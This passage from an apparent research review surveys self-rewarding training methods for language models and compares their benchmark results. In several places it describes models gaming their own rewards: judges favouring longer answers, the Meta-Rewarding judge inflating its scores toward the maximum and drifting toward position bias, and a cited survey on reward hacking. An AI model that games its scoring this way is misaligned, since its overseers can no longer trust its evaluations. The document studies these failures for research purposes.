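Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of SCIR by repeating the third round with one part removed each time. The model reached 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the agreement filter. Both scores are well above the 18.49% it started the round with, so neither part is essential.

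As with repeated judgements, the two scores can share a bias, but on RewardBench they were right more often when they agreed than either score was alone. SCIR still needs a student that can pick the better of two answers slightly more often than chance in at least one of these ways, but the student doesn't need to be able to write a justification or use a five-point scale.

### Rewards from the constraints in a request

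Many requests state conditions that an answer either meets or doesn't, such as a word limit or a particular audience. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used these conditions to produce labels without a judge.

In an invented example, a model answers a request to explain how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The method then adds the condition that the explanation should suit a ten-year-old, and the model answers again. The second answer probably suits a ten-year-old better, since the model was trying to meet the condition, so the method labels it as meeting the condition and the first answer as failing it. The method adds up to five conditions, one at a time, and gets a pair of labels for each.

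Ren and colleagues used about 14,000 such examples to train a classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to meet a given condition. A script checks conditions that can be tested exactly, such as whether the answer is valid JSON. The reward for an answer is its average score across all the conditions. They trained the student with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same request.

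The labels can be wrong, because the first answer might have suited a child by luck and the second might have failed. But they seem good enough. When three annotators ranked 50 sets of five answers, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 with the order the method assumes. A classifier trained on human labels was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the one trained on automatic labels.

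Ren and colleagues compared this with self-rewarding training on two 7-billion-parameter models, using the same requests. One was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and the other a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The three tests all measure how well a model obeys stated conditions:

| Model and test | Start | Self-rewarding | Constraint rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, IFEval | 61.7 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
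| ...CFBench | 36.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| ...FollowBench | 41.7 | 44.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, IFEval | 73.9 | 75.2 | 78.9 |
| ...CFBench | 47.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| ...FollowBench | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |

Constraint rewards beat self-rewarding by 2.1 to 6.6 points, but these tests heavily favour constraint rewards. The self-rewarding runs used the original additive prompt, which does not mention individual conditions. On WritingBench, a test of general writing, constraint rewards raised Qwen2.5 7B's score only from 5.7 to 5.8 out of ten, and one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 7.6 to 7.1. The method teaches a model to do what a request specifies but does little to improve the answer in other ways.

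This method works with very small students. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct rose from 43.6 to 65.2 on IFEval, with a classifier made from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5 32B started higher and gained only 2.6 points. The student has to meet a condition more often when asked to than when not asked, which is much easier than grading answers.

The method still uses some outside help, since GPT-4o wrote the conditions. The classifier is also a separate network that stays fixed while the student trains, so this isn't strictly a self-rewarding loop.

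Even a strong judge can do better by considering one condition at a time. The R1-distilled student scored 72.5 on IFEval and 46.0 on CFBench when QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, judged each condition separately, compared with 69.9 and 45.0 when QwQ gave one verdict on the whole answer. The small classifier's advantage is speed. It took about 0.3 seconds to score a set of answers, while QwQ took 37.

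*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team, tested the reward design on the same R1-distilled model. Replacing the classifier's probabilities with yes-or-no verdicts cut the IFEval score from 71.7 to 69.9. Dropping the scripts and leaving every condition to the classifier cut it to 67.5. So it is worth writing scripts for all the conditions they can check.

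### Guessing the request from the answer

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* proposes a method called FLIP for models with up to 8 billion parameters. The scoring model is given only the answer and predicts the instruction that produced it. The score is the word overlap (F1) between the predicted instruction and the real one. If a user asks how to remove a wine stain but the answer explains why wine stains cotton, the predicted instruction might be "Explain why red wine stains fabric", which overlaps only partly with the real one.

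The paper tested 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where the scorer has to find the best of four answers and random guessing would get 25%. The models averaged 17.3% when prompted to rate each answer on a scale and 34.5% with FLIP. Scores from the rating prompt varied a good deal between generations of models. Qwen3 8B reached 32.2%, while a Llama 3 model of the same size reached only 15.5%. FLIP raised these scores to 39.7% and 35.1%.

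Almost all of FLIP's success came from the part of the test that checks whether a scorer can spot off-topic answers, where it averaged 59.6%. On factual accuracy, precise instructions and mathematics it got between 23% and 28%, which is close to guessing. That is a problem for self-rewarding training, because several answers from one reasonably capable model will usually all be on topic. The paper reports gains from using FLIP to choose among 16 answers by a single 8-billion-parameter model, and from using it as the reward in reinforcement learning, but neither experiment had a model score its own answers. FLIP also needs answers long enough to reveal the request, and it can't handle requests that the model ought to refuse.

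### An outside reward model

The most obvious substitute is a reward model someone else has trained. The student then doesn't need to be able to judge answers, only to produce ones that differ in quality. The reward model also doesn't change between rounds, so the student's mistakes can't corrupt it.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much that stability can matter in the safety experiment described earlier. In their most extreme case, the student's starting verdicts agreed with GPT-5 only 17% of the time. After the first update, the share of good answers fell another 48.8 points when the judge kept changing with the student, and 6.0 points when the judge was frozen. Correcting some of the student's wrong verdicts also helped. With corrections, the share of good answers rose by 5.7 points over three rounds, compared with 2.3 points without them.

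If a separate frozen model scores the answers, the method is no longer self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues set out to replace that arrangement, but it may still be the right choice for a developer who just wants a better model.

A larger outside model does not always score answers better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* replaced Llama 3 8B's own judgements in the first round with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 25.47% to 24.63%, whereas it rose to 27.85% when Llama judged its own answers. The paper suggests that Starling's tendency to score long answers higher may explain the drop.

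The 27.85% comes from the paper's extended method, which also trains the student on comparisons of its own judgements. The plain self-rewarding loop reached 26.93%, so the fairer gap is 2.3 points. That comparison covers one round with one reward model, and other results favor reward models. Skywork's reward model clearly beat the judge prompt on Mistral 7B, where the student's own judgements were close to random. The paper also cites SPPO, a similar procedure that starts from the same Llama model but uses an outside reward model. SPPO reached 38.77%, while the plain loop reached 35.49% after four rounds.

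The student's own judging ability may explain some of this, since a student that is guessing is easy to outperform. Another factor, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that outside reward models learn from other models' answers and may be less reliable on the student's.

### Matching the substitute to the problem

The 400 human-ranked answers from the test before training can check any of these scorers. A developer can compute implicit rewards for the same answers, or run an outside reward model on them, and compare the pairwise accuracies directly. Which substitute to try first depends on what went wrong:

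| Problem found in the test | Substitute to try | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Many scores are unreadable | Implicit reward, or a verdict read from the model's probabilities | For the implicit reward, a student that has already been through DPO |
| Scores are readable but mostly tied | Implicit reward, which almost never ties | The same |
| Untied pairs are right little more than half the time | Outside reward model | One that does better on this student's answers |
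| The judge prompt and implicit reward are each only slightly better than chance | Training on their agreement, as in SCIR | Some preference pairs to teach the judge prompt |
| The judge ignores stated conditions | Scripts and a classifier for each condition | A student that meets conditions more often when asked |
| Off-topic answers score well | FLIP | Fairly long answers |
| Longer answers win too often | A length penalty that brings the average gap to zero | A scorer that is otherwise sound |

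The length problem can occur alongside any of the others, and changing the scorer won't necessarily fix it. Each new scorer's accuracy therefore needs to be checked on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

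## What happens when the rounds are repeated

Each round of self-rewarding training changes how the model judges answers as well as how it writes them, so improvement in the first round doesn't guarantee improvement in later rounds. In the original experiment, both abilities improved together. In later experiments, the answers sometimes improved while the judging didn't, and in the longest run, repeated training eventually made the model much worse.

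### The original 70-billion-parameter run

Yuan and colleagues count the seed-trained model as their first iteration, so their three iterations contain only two self-scored rounds:

| Measure | After seed training | After one self-scored round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairwise accuracy as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
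| Spearman correlation with human rankings | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 78.14% | 74.84% | 72.35% |

The final win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), and slightly lower than that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (22.07%). The second round helped about as much as the first. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model after one round won 55.5% of the time against the seed-trained model and lost 11.7%. The model after two rounds won 47.7% of the time against the one-round model and lost 12.5%.

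Human judges, like GPT-4, found that later versions beat the answer-tuned baseline by more. The researchers compared each version's answers with the baseline's on 50 requests, without knowing which model had written which. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. But the judges were the paper's own authors, and a percentage based on 50 requests can easily be off by 14 points either way.

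The gains were smallest in mathematics, code and reasoning. On MT-Bench's reasoning questions, the final model scored 4.80, below the 5.30 of the baseline that had never judged its own answers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the Open Assistant data, which contains few such requests. The marking scheme may also contribute, since none of its five points requires checking whether a calculation is right.

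Scores on seven of the nine standard benchmarks fell in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly similar, and they point out that several of these benchmarks measure which multiple-choice option the model assigns the highest probability, which isn't what the loop trains. That can't explain the drops over the two rounds of 2.6 points on GSM8K and 3.6 points on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, because both require the model to produce the answer itself.

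### How much of the gain is length

The answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates in the table don't correct for it. Dubois and colleagues showed that length alone can have a large effect on the raw win rate. Yuan and colleagues accept that length may be a factor but don't estimate how much it contributed. The human evaluation doesn't settle the question either, because people may also favour longer answers.

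The best evidence that the loop can do more than lengthen answers comes from a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that over four rounds of the plain loop, with some length control, the model's answers grew only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% to 35.49%. So length probably explains part of the original gain, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

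Training can also make answers shorter. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used DPO to make a model sound more like spoken conversation. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 68% of the pairs on which the judges agreed, and DPO made the model's answers too short. Using only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 30 characters didn't prevent this, because the casual style that the judges liked tends to be brief. Adding a small loss term for imitating the preferred answers fixed the problem.

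### Whether better answering makes a better judge

The seed judging data improved the original model's judging the most, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-scored rounds then added 3 points without any new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues attribute this later gain to the model getting better at following instructions in general.

A three-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the model became a better judge. If each of the 541 evaluation examples contains one answer, the test covers about 190 requests and a little over 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The rank correlation also rose in both rounds, which makes pure luck less likely. But the judge could have come to agree with people more by favoring longer answers, if people had ranked those higher. Yuan and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer was shorter.

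The run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a better test, because the model's answers improved a great deal but its judging didn't. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the first round, peaked at 64.1% after the second and ended at 61.5%. The researchers also had the model pick its best and worst answers to each request, and compared its choices with GPT-4's. Agreement fell from 61.7% to 54.9% after two rounds, then rose to 64.4%.

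So getting better at answering doesn't automatically make a model better at judging. The 70-billion-parameter model may have had more to gain because it began with far less instruction tuning than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but nobody has tested that explanation. The smaller model's answers kept improving for four rounds even though its judging stayed mediocre, which suggests that the loop can improve answers to some extent with only the judging ability the model starts with.

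### Meta-Rewarding, or training the judge on its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* addresses this by training the judging directly. The same model takes on a third task, comparing two of its own judgements of one answer. Each round begins like the plain loop, with seven answers to each request and 11 judgements of each answer, and then adds these steps:

1. For each request, choose the answer whose 11 scores vary most, since this is where the judge is least certain.
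2. Show the model the request, the answer, the marking scheme and two of the judgements, and ask which judgement applies the scheme more accurately. Repeat this for every pair of judgements, in both orders. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, so this takes up to 110 comparisons per request.
3. Correct for a preference for the first or second position. If the judgement listed first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6.
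4. Convert the results into a rating for each judgement, using the same kind of formula as chess ratings.
5. Pair the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one, and drop the pair if the preferred judgement is too long.
6. Run DPO on the pairs of judgements together with the usual pairs of answers.

Suppose the model twice judges an answer that lists the steps for removing a wine stain in order but is slightly too long. In one judgement it gives the answer 5 points and calls it flawless. In the other it gives 4 and mentions the excess length. The second judgement follows the marking scheme better, so it should win a sound comparison, and DPO would then make the model more likely to notice such flaws.

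The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds and ran the last two on answers alone:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Win rate, plain loop | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people, plain loop | Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After seed judging data | 25.47% | 25.47% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
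| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

(The win rates are length-controlled. The untouched model scored 22.92%.)

Meta-Rewarding finished about 4 points ahead, but most of that gap opened in the fourth round, after the judge training had stopped. Meta-Rewarding also used stronger length control from the second round on, with $\rho$ at 0.32 and then 0.4. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the plain loop's fourth round gave only 35.83%, so a higher $\rho$ in that round alone doesn't explain the final gap, though the higher values in earlier rounds may have contributed. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult requests, Meta-Rewarding ended at 29.1% and the plain loop at 27.3%, with overlapping margins of error.

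The model's judgments agreed with people's less often after the first round, but agreement rose to 66.6% in the second and returned to its starting level by the fourth. The paper suggests that agreement later fell because the model's own answers had become too different from the human-written ones in this test. Agreement with GPT-4 on the starting model's answers held up better. By the fourth round it was 57.4%, compared with 53.0% for the plain loop.

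### Why Meta-Rewarding stopped training the judge

The model's comparisons of judgements quickly became biased towards higher scores. Before training, it preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time, and after one round it did so 98% of the time. DPO then taught the judge to score generously, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds.

Scoring every answer too high by the same amount would do no harm, but scores can't go above 5, so the differences between scores shrink as more answers approach the maximum. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole points.

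The model's preference for the first position also grew, despite the correction. It chose the first-listed judgement in 44% of comparisons before training and 68% after one round. When both judgements gave the same score, the figure rose from 48% to 88%, so position mostly decided those comparisons. The researchers say this bias held back further improvement in the third round.

The underlying difficulty is that the model checks its judgements with the same ability that produced them. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a related method, Self-Rationalization, which can instead prefer the judgement whose score matches a known correct one. This avoids the problem but requires someone to supply the correct scores.

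### CREAM, or trusting the labels less when successive models disagree

Wang and colleagues accept that the judge will make mistakes and try to limit their effect on training. When two answers are about equally good, the model still has to label one as better, and the next version of the model may well reverse the order. Their method, CREAM, measures how often the order reverses and weakens the training labels accordingly.

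The model writes five answers to each request and ranks them by implicit reward, without a judge prompt. CREAM then ranks the same answers using the previous round's model:

| | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | A | B | C | D | E |
| Previous model | A | C | B | E | D |

Five answers make ten pairs. The two rankings disagree about B and C and about D and E, and they agree about the other eight pairs. The agreement rate $C$ is therefore 0.8. (Wang and colleagues calculate it from the Kendall correlation, which is 0.6 here, as $(0.6+1)/2$.)

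The preference pair is still A over E, but the loss now mixes both possible labels:

$$L_{\text{CREAM}}=C\,L(\text{A over E})+(1-C)\,L(\text{E over A})$$

In ordinary DPO, strengthening the model's preference for A over E always lowers the loss. This mixed loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that A is better equals $C$, which is 80% here, and it rises if the probability goes higher. If the rankings agreed on only half the pairs, as random rankings would, the loss would be lowest when the model treated A and E as equal.

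CREAM averages $C$ over all the requests in a round, so it softens every pair by the same amount, even when both models rank the pair in the same order.

For the first round, Wang and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.39 between the first two trained models, a figure they call acceptable. Below 0.5, however, the formula gives more weight to the reversed label than to the original, so taken literally, this round would train the model against its own ranking. Another of their tables gives 0.73 for the same two models under CREAM, so it isn't clear which value the training used.

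Without the softening, successive models agreed on only 39% and then 46% of pairs, worse than chance. With CREAM, they agreed on 73% and then 92%.

Most experiments with self-rewarding training stop after two to four rounds. Wang and colleagues ran Llama 3 for six iterations, counting the seed training as the first. These are average accuracies over the five tests of science, social reasoning and arithmetic:

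| Stage | Plain loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Seed answer data | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| Self-scored round 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| Round 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| Round 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| Round 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| Round 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

The plain loop gained less than a point, then lost more than 12 points. Its arithmetic score fell from 78.4% to 59.3%. The losses grew each round, so the small loss in round 2 was an early sign of larger ones. CREAM peaked in round 3 and then fell by about a point.

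Measuring the agreement seems to help. When Wang and colleagues did so, the model reached 83.37% after two rounds. It reached 81.29% when they instead used a fixed amount of softening, chosen by trying several values, and 81.81% when they used a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

But two models can agree and both be wrong. If both favour long answers, their rankings will agree, and CREAM will treat the labels as reliable. CREAM's own models never ranked more than about 70% of pairs correctly. The plain loop here also used implicit rewards, so its collapse doesn't show that a loop with a judge prompt would fail in the same way or at the same point.

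### When the better and worse answers become too similar

Even if the judge stays accurate, the pairs can become less useful for training, because the model's worst answers get closer in quality to its best and there is less to learn from comparing them. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured this on Llama 3.1 8B by having GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from each round. Over four rounds of the plain loop, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of what it had been.

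This directly weakens DPO. Each adjustment pushes the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse one down. When the answers are nearly the same, the two pushes act on the same parameters in opposite directions and largely cancel. The paper proves a version of this, in which the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers limits the size of the adjustment.

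The paper's plain loop had not collapsed after four rounds, although the paper describes the result as a collapse of training. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to 13.29% in the first round and reached 19.92% in the fourth. The later gains were smaller and less even, which is consistent with a weakening signal.

The proposed fix takes rejected answers from the past and preferred answers from the future:

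1. The current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a request, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one, and this often comes from the starting model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it takes its place.
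5. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Two rounds of the new method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 19.92% for four rounds of the plain loop. Both used four DPO runs, though the new method requires generating and scoring more answers. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. Using them without the future model gave 25.73% after four rounds.

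This doesn't fix the model's flaws as a judge. When the researchers replaced the model's own scores with those of Auto-J 13B, a model trained for judging, both the plain loop and the new method improved. They also say that their method would stop working if the plain loop brought no improvement, because it works by amplifying that improvement.

### Successors that get their labels from elsewhere

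Several 2026 methods keep the idea of improving the evaluation as the model improves, but stop the judge from learning from its own scores.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses three models: a Challenger that writes difficult tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. Each round then retrains the Judge on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In the other, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single attempt.

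For the wine stain, the parts might be how to treat a fresh stain, how to treat a dried one, and how to wash the shirt afterwards. The combined answer will usually be more complete but also longer, so these labels could teach the Judge to reward length.

With Qwen3 base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as Challenger and Solver, J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with declined after two. It beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without. Retraining the Judge worked better than freezing it. This is only weak evidence on whether a model can learn to judge without outside help, because the other methods were also systems that write their own tasks, and J-Zero's Judge began as an outside reward model with 8 billion parameters.

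*EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and trains a model to write scoring criteria for each question. That model is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of answers correctly. The answering model then trains on the resulting scores. People can read the criteria, which makes it easier to notice if they have begun to reward something silly.

Researchers disagree about how far self-rewarding training can go without human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, concludes that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and calls outside human preference data a strict prerequisite. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the milder claim that many self-trained judges still depend on a supervised start, human-written requests or a human-designed judging format. The original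 loop depended on a supervised start, a human-designed judging format and human rankings.

### A theory of why repetition helps

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. In their theory, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, rather than a score from a judge prompt. An answer therefore scores well if the model was already likely to write it.

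They measure the starting model with a condition number, $\kappa$. If $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that the model in round $t$ considers most probable for request $x$, then

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

A model that gives its top answer a probability of 50% on one request and 10% on another has $\kappa=(2+10)/2=6$. A completely certain model has $\kappa=1$.

Long answers make $\kappa$ very large. Suppose the most probable answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and none of them has a probability above 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0000266, so $\kappa$ is at least about 37,600. With 200 such tokens, $\kappa$ is at least about 1.4 billion.

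For a single round, Fu and colleagues prove a lower limit on failure, which they define as giving the top answer a probability of one half or less. On the hardest problems, with $n$ training samples, no method can bring the failure rate below roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, a model with $\kappa_0$ of 37,600 would need about 3.8 million samples to get this down to 10%. The first round of the original experiment used 3,964 pairs.

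One half matters because models often write by picking the most likely next word at each step, which can miss the most probable answer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "Use" and then split into many versions, none above 10%, while the other 40% are all one answer beginning with "Blot". The "Blot" answer is the most probable, but a model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Use" and never produces it.

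For $T$ rounds, the share of requests on which the top answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{F+S_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad F=c^{-1/2},\qquad S_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the smallest lead that the top answer has over the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model assigns to its top answer for any request. Only $S_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and $S_T$ shrinks exponentially as rounds are added. Fu and colleagues conclude that the starting model's influence fades, leaving an error that doesn't depend on that model.

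The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, which undermines this conclusion. If the starting model gives its top answers low probabilities, $c$ is low. The guarantee also still depends on the starting model through $F$, which doesn't shrink with more rounds and is never smaller than $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$ and the largest $\kappa_0$ that this $c$ allows, 100, $F+S_T$ is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and never goes below 10. For a given $c$, extra rounds can improve the guarantee by a factor of two at most.

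A larger problem for anyone hoping to skip the judge is that the theory never mentions correct answers. The top answer is whatever the model finds most probable. Under the usual DPO objective, this reward gives each answer a new probability proportional to $\pi_t^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, that means squaring the old probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Here is what happens to a model that starts out 60% in favour of a wrong answer:

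| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 1.04 |

By the theory's measure this is a success, since $\kappa$ has fallen almost to 1. The model has become more confident and more consistent, but it now gives the right answer a tenth as often. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds aren't aimed at any outside standard of preference. Yet they also present the result as a safeguard against a model amplifying its own biases, and in this example the model amplifies its bias.

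Confidence can still be a useful reward where a model is usually right. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared ways of choosing DPO pairs for small models. On GSM8K, a confidence score based on the model's probabilities correlated at 0.56 with a strong judge's scores, while the model's own verdicts correlated at -0.2. In one DPO comparison, choosing pairs by confidence raised accuracy by 3.3%, compared with 1.5% for the model's own verdicts and 7.7% for the strong judge. So at least in arithmetic, a small model's confidence may be a better guide than its verdicts, though a competent judge is better than either.

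An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but a request for advice about a wine stain has thousands of good ones. A model that met the theory's standard on such requests would write the same text, word for word, more than half the time. A self-rewarding loop would then have very little to compare.

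## Which model sizes have been reported to work

Self-rewarding training has improved models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It has also made models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters worse, so size alone doesn't predict the result.

For this comparison, a run worked if the model beat its starting model on a test it didn't score itself. The starting model is the model that enters the first self-scored round, so improvements from seed data don't count.

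Most runs in the table come from studies already described. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds runs on mathematics. "Five tests" means the tests of science, social reasoning and arithmetic that Wang and colleagues used for CREAM. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates unless marked raw, and all scores are percentages.

| Parameters | Starting model | How it scored answers | Outside help | Test | Score before, then after each round | Source |
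|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Llama 2, probably Chat | Implicit reward | Human-written answers | Five tests | 49.35 → 48.00 → 40.08 | Wang and colleagues |
| 7B | Mistral, tuned on example answers | Judge prompt | Judgements by Llama 3 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | 10.65 → 12.58 → … → 10.74 | Zhou and colleagues |
| 7B | Zephyr, after DPO | Judge prompt | Preferences rated by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.69 → 15.36 → 14.14 | Chen and colleagues |
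| 7B | Zephyr, after DPO | Implicit reward | Preferences rated by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.69 → 19.03 → 20.71 | Chen and colleagues |
| 7B | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Judge prompt | Conditions written by GPT-4o | IFEval | 73.9 → 75.2 (final) | Ren and colleagues |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, seed-trained | Judge prompt | Solutions split into steps by o1 | Six maths tests | 51.9 → 50.2 → 51.1 → 53.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
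| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, seed-trained | Comparing single steps | Judgements by o1 | Six maths tests | 51.3 → 53.8 → 54.2 → 55.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 8B | Llama 3, probably Instruct | Judge prompt | Human-written answers | Five tests | 80.24 → 77.62 → 77.17 | Wang and colleagues |
| 8B | Llama 3, probably Instruct | Implicit reward | Human-written answers | Five tests | 80.24 → 80.99 → 80.71 | Wang and colleagues |
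| 8B | Llama 3 base, seed-trained | Implicit reward | Human-written answers | Five tests | 34.52 → 33.62 → 35.55 | Wang and colleagues |
| 8B | Llama 3, after DPO | Judge prompt | Preferences rated by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.20 → 20.30 → 21.80 | Chen and colleagues |
| 8B | Llama 3, after DPO | Implicit reward | Preferences rated by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.20 → 25.08 → 27.55 | Chen and colleagues |
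| 8B | Llama 3 Instruct, taught to judge | Judge prompt | Judgements by Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.47 → 26.93 → 30.38 → 34.87 → 35.49 | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* |
| 8B | Llama 3.1, taught to judge | Judge prompt | Judgements by GPT-4o | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.73 → 13.29 → … → 19.92 | *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* |
| 13B | Llama 2, probably Chat | Implicit reward | Human-written answers | Five tests | 55.41 → 54.88 → 49.33 | Wang and colleagues |
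| 70B | Llama 2 base, seed-trained | Judge prompt | Human-written answers and rankings | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 9.94 → 15.38 → 20.44 | Yuan and colleagues |
| 72B | Qwen2.5-Math, seed-trained | Judge prompt | Solutions split into steps by o1 | Six maths tests | 57.1 → 58.7 → 58.5 → 55.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 72B | Qwen2.5-Math, seed-trained | Comparing single steps | Judgements by o1 | Six maths tests | 55.9 → 59.4 → 59.3 → 60.6 | Zhang and colleagues |

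Ten of these runs used a judge prompt on whole answers, and eight of the ten ended above where they started. But five of the eight gained less than 4 points, and Mistral gained only 0.09. The other three gained 10 or 11 points, and they used two 8-billion-parameter models and the original 70-billion-parameter one. All three models learned from judging examples before the first round, and all three gains are on AlpacaEval 2. (Mistral had judging examples too, so they don't guarantee success.)

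Nine of the ten were also baselines in papers that propose another method. Researchers have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, so the weaker results may understate what the plain loop can do at those sizes.

### Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters

The Llama 2 runs in CREAM are the clearest failures. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.35 points in the first round and almost 8 in the second. On ARC-Easy's science questions, it fell from 60.4% to 46.6% over the two rounds, while its arithmetic score fell by less than 2 points. The 13-billion-parameter model declined more slowly but still lost about 6 points on average, and its arithmetic score dropped from 36.1% to 20.8%.

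Wang and colleagues don't name the exact versions they started from, but they label one model in a separate test as a "NO-Chat" version, which implies that the others were chat models. Their starting scores on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, also suggest this. Llama 2 7B scored 23.7%, Llama 2 13B scored 35.0% and Llama 3 8B scored 78.0%, while *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured 11.6%, 21.6% and 45.7% for the base versions. The two teams prompted the models differently, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this large. If these were chat models, a lack of instruction tuning can't be what went wrong.

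The models were large enough to learn from preference pairs. Llama 2 7B's problem was its own scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with scores from an outside reward model, which could also use the correct answers, Llama 2 7B's average rose from 49.35% to 58.86% after one round and 59.35% after two.

Those scores were implicit rewards, and the way the experiment calculated them may be part of the problem. As in the Mistral 7B run with implicit rewards, the first round's scores could only reflect what the model had learned from imitating example answers, which has little to do with whether an answer picks the right option in a science question. A larger model would have the same difficulty.

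Wang and colleagues tried the judge prompt only on Llama 3, so the Llama 2 results don't show whether a 7- or 13-billion-parameter model of that generation could use one.

### Why two runs with Llama 3 8B disagree

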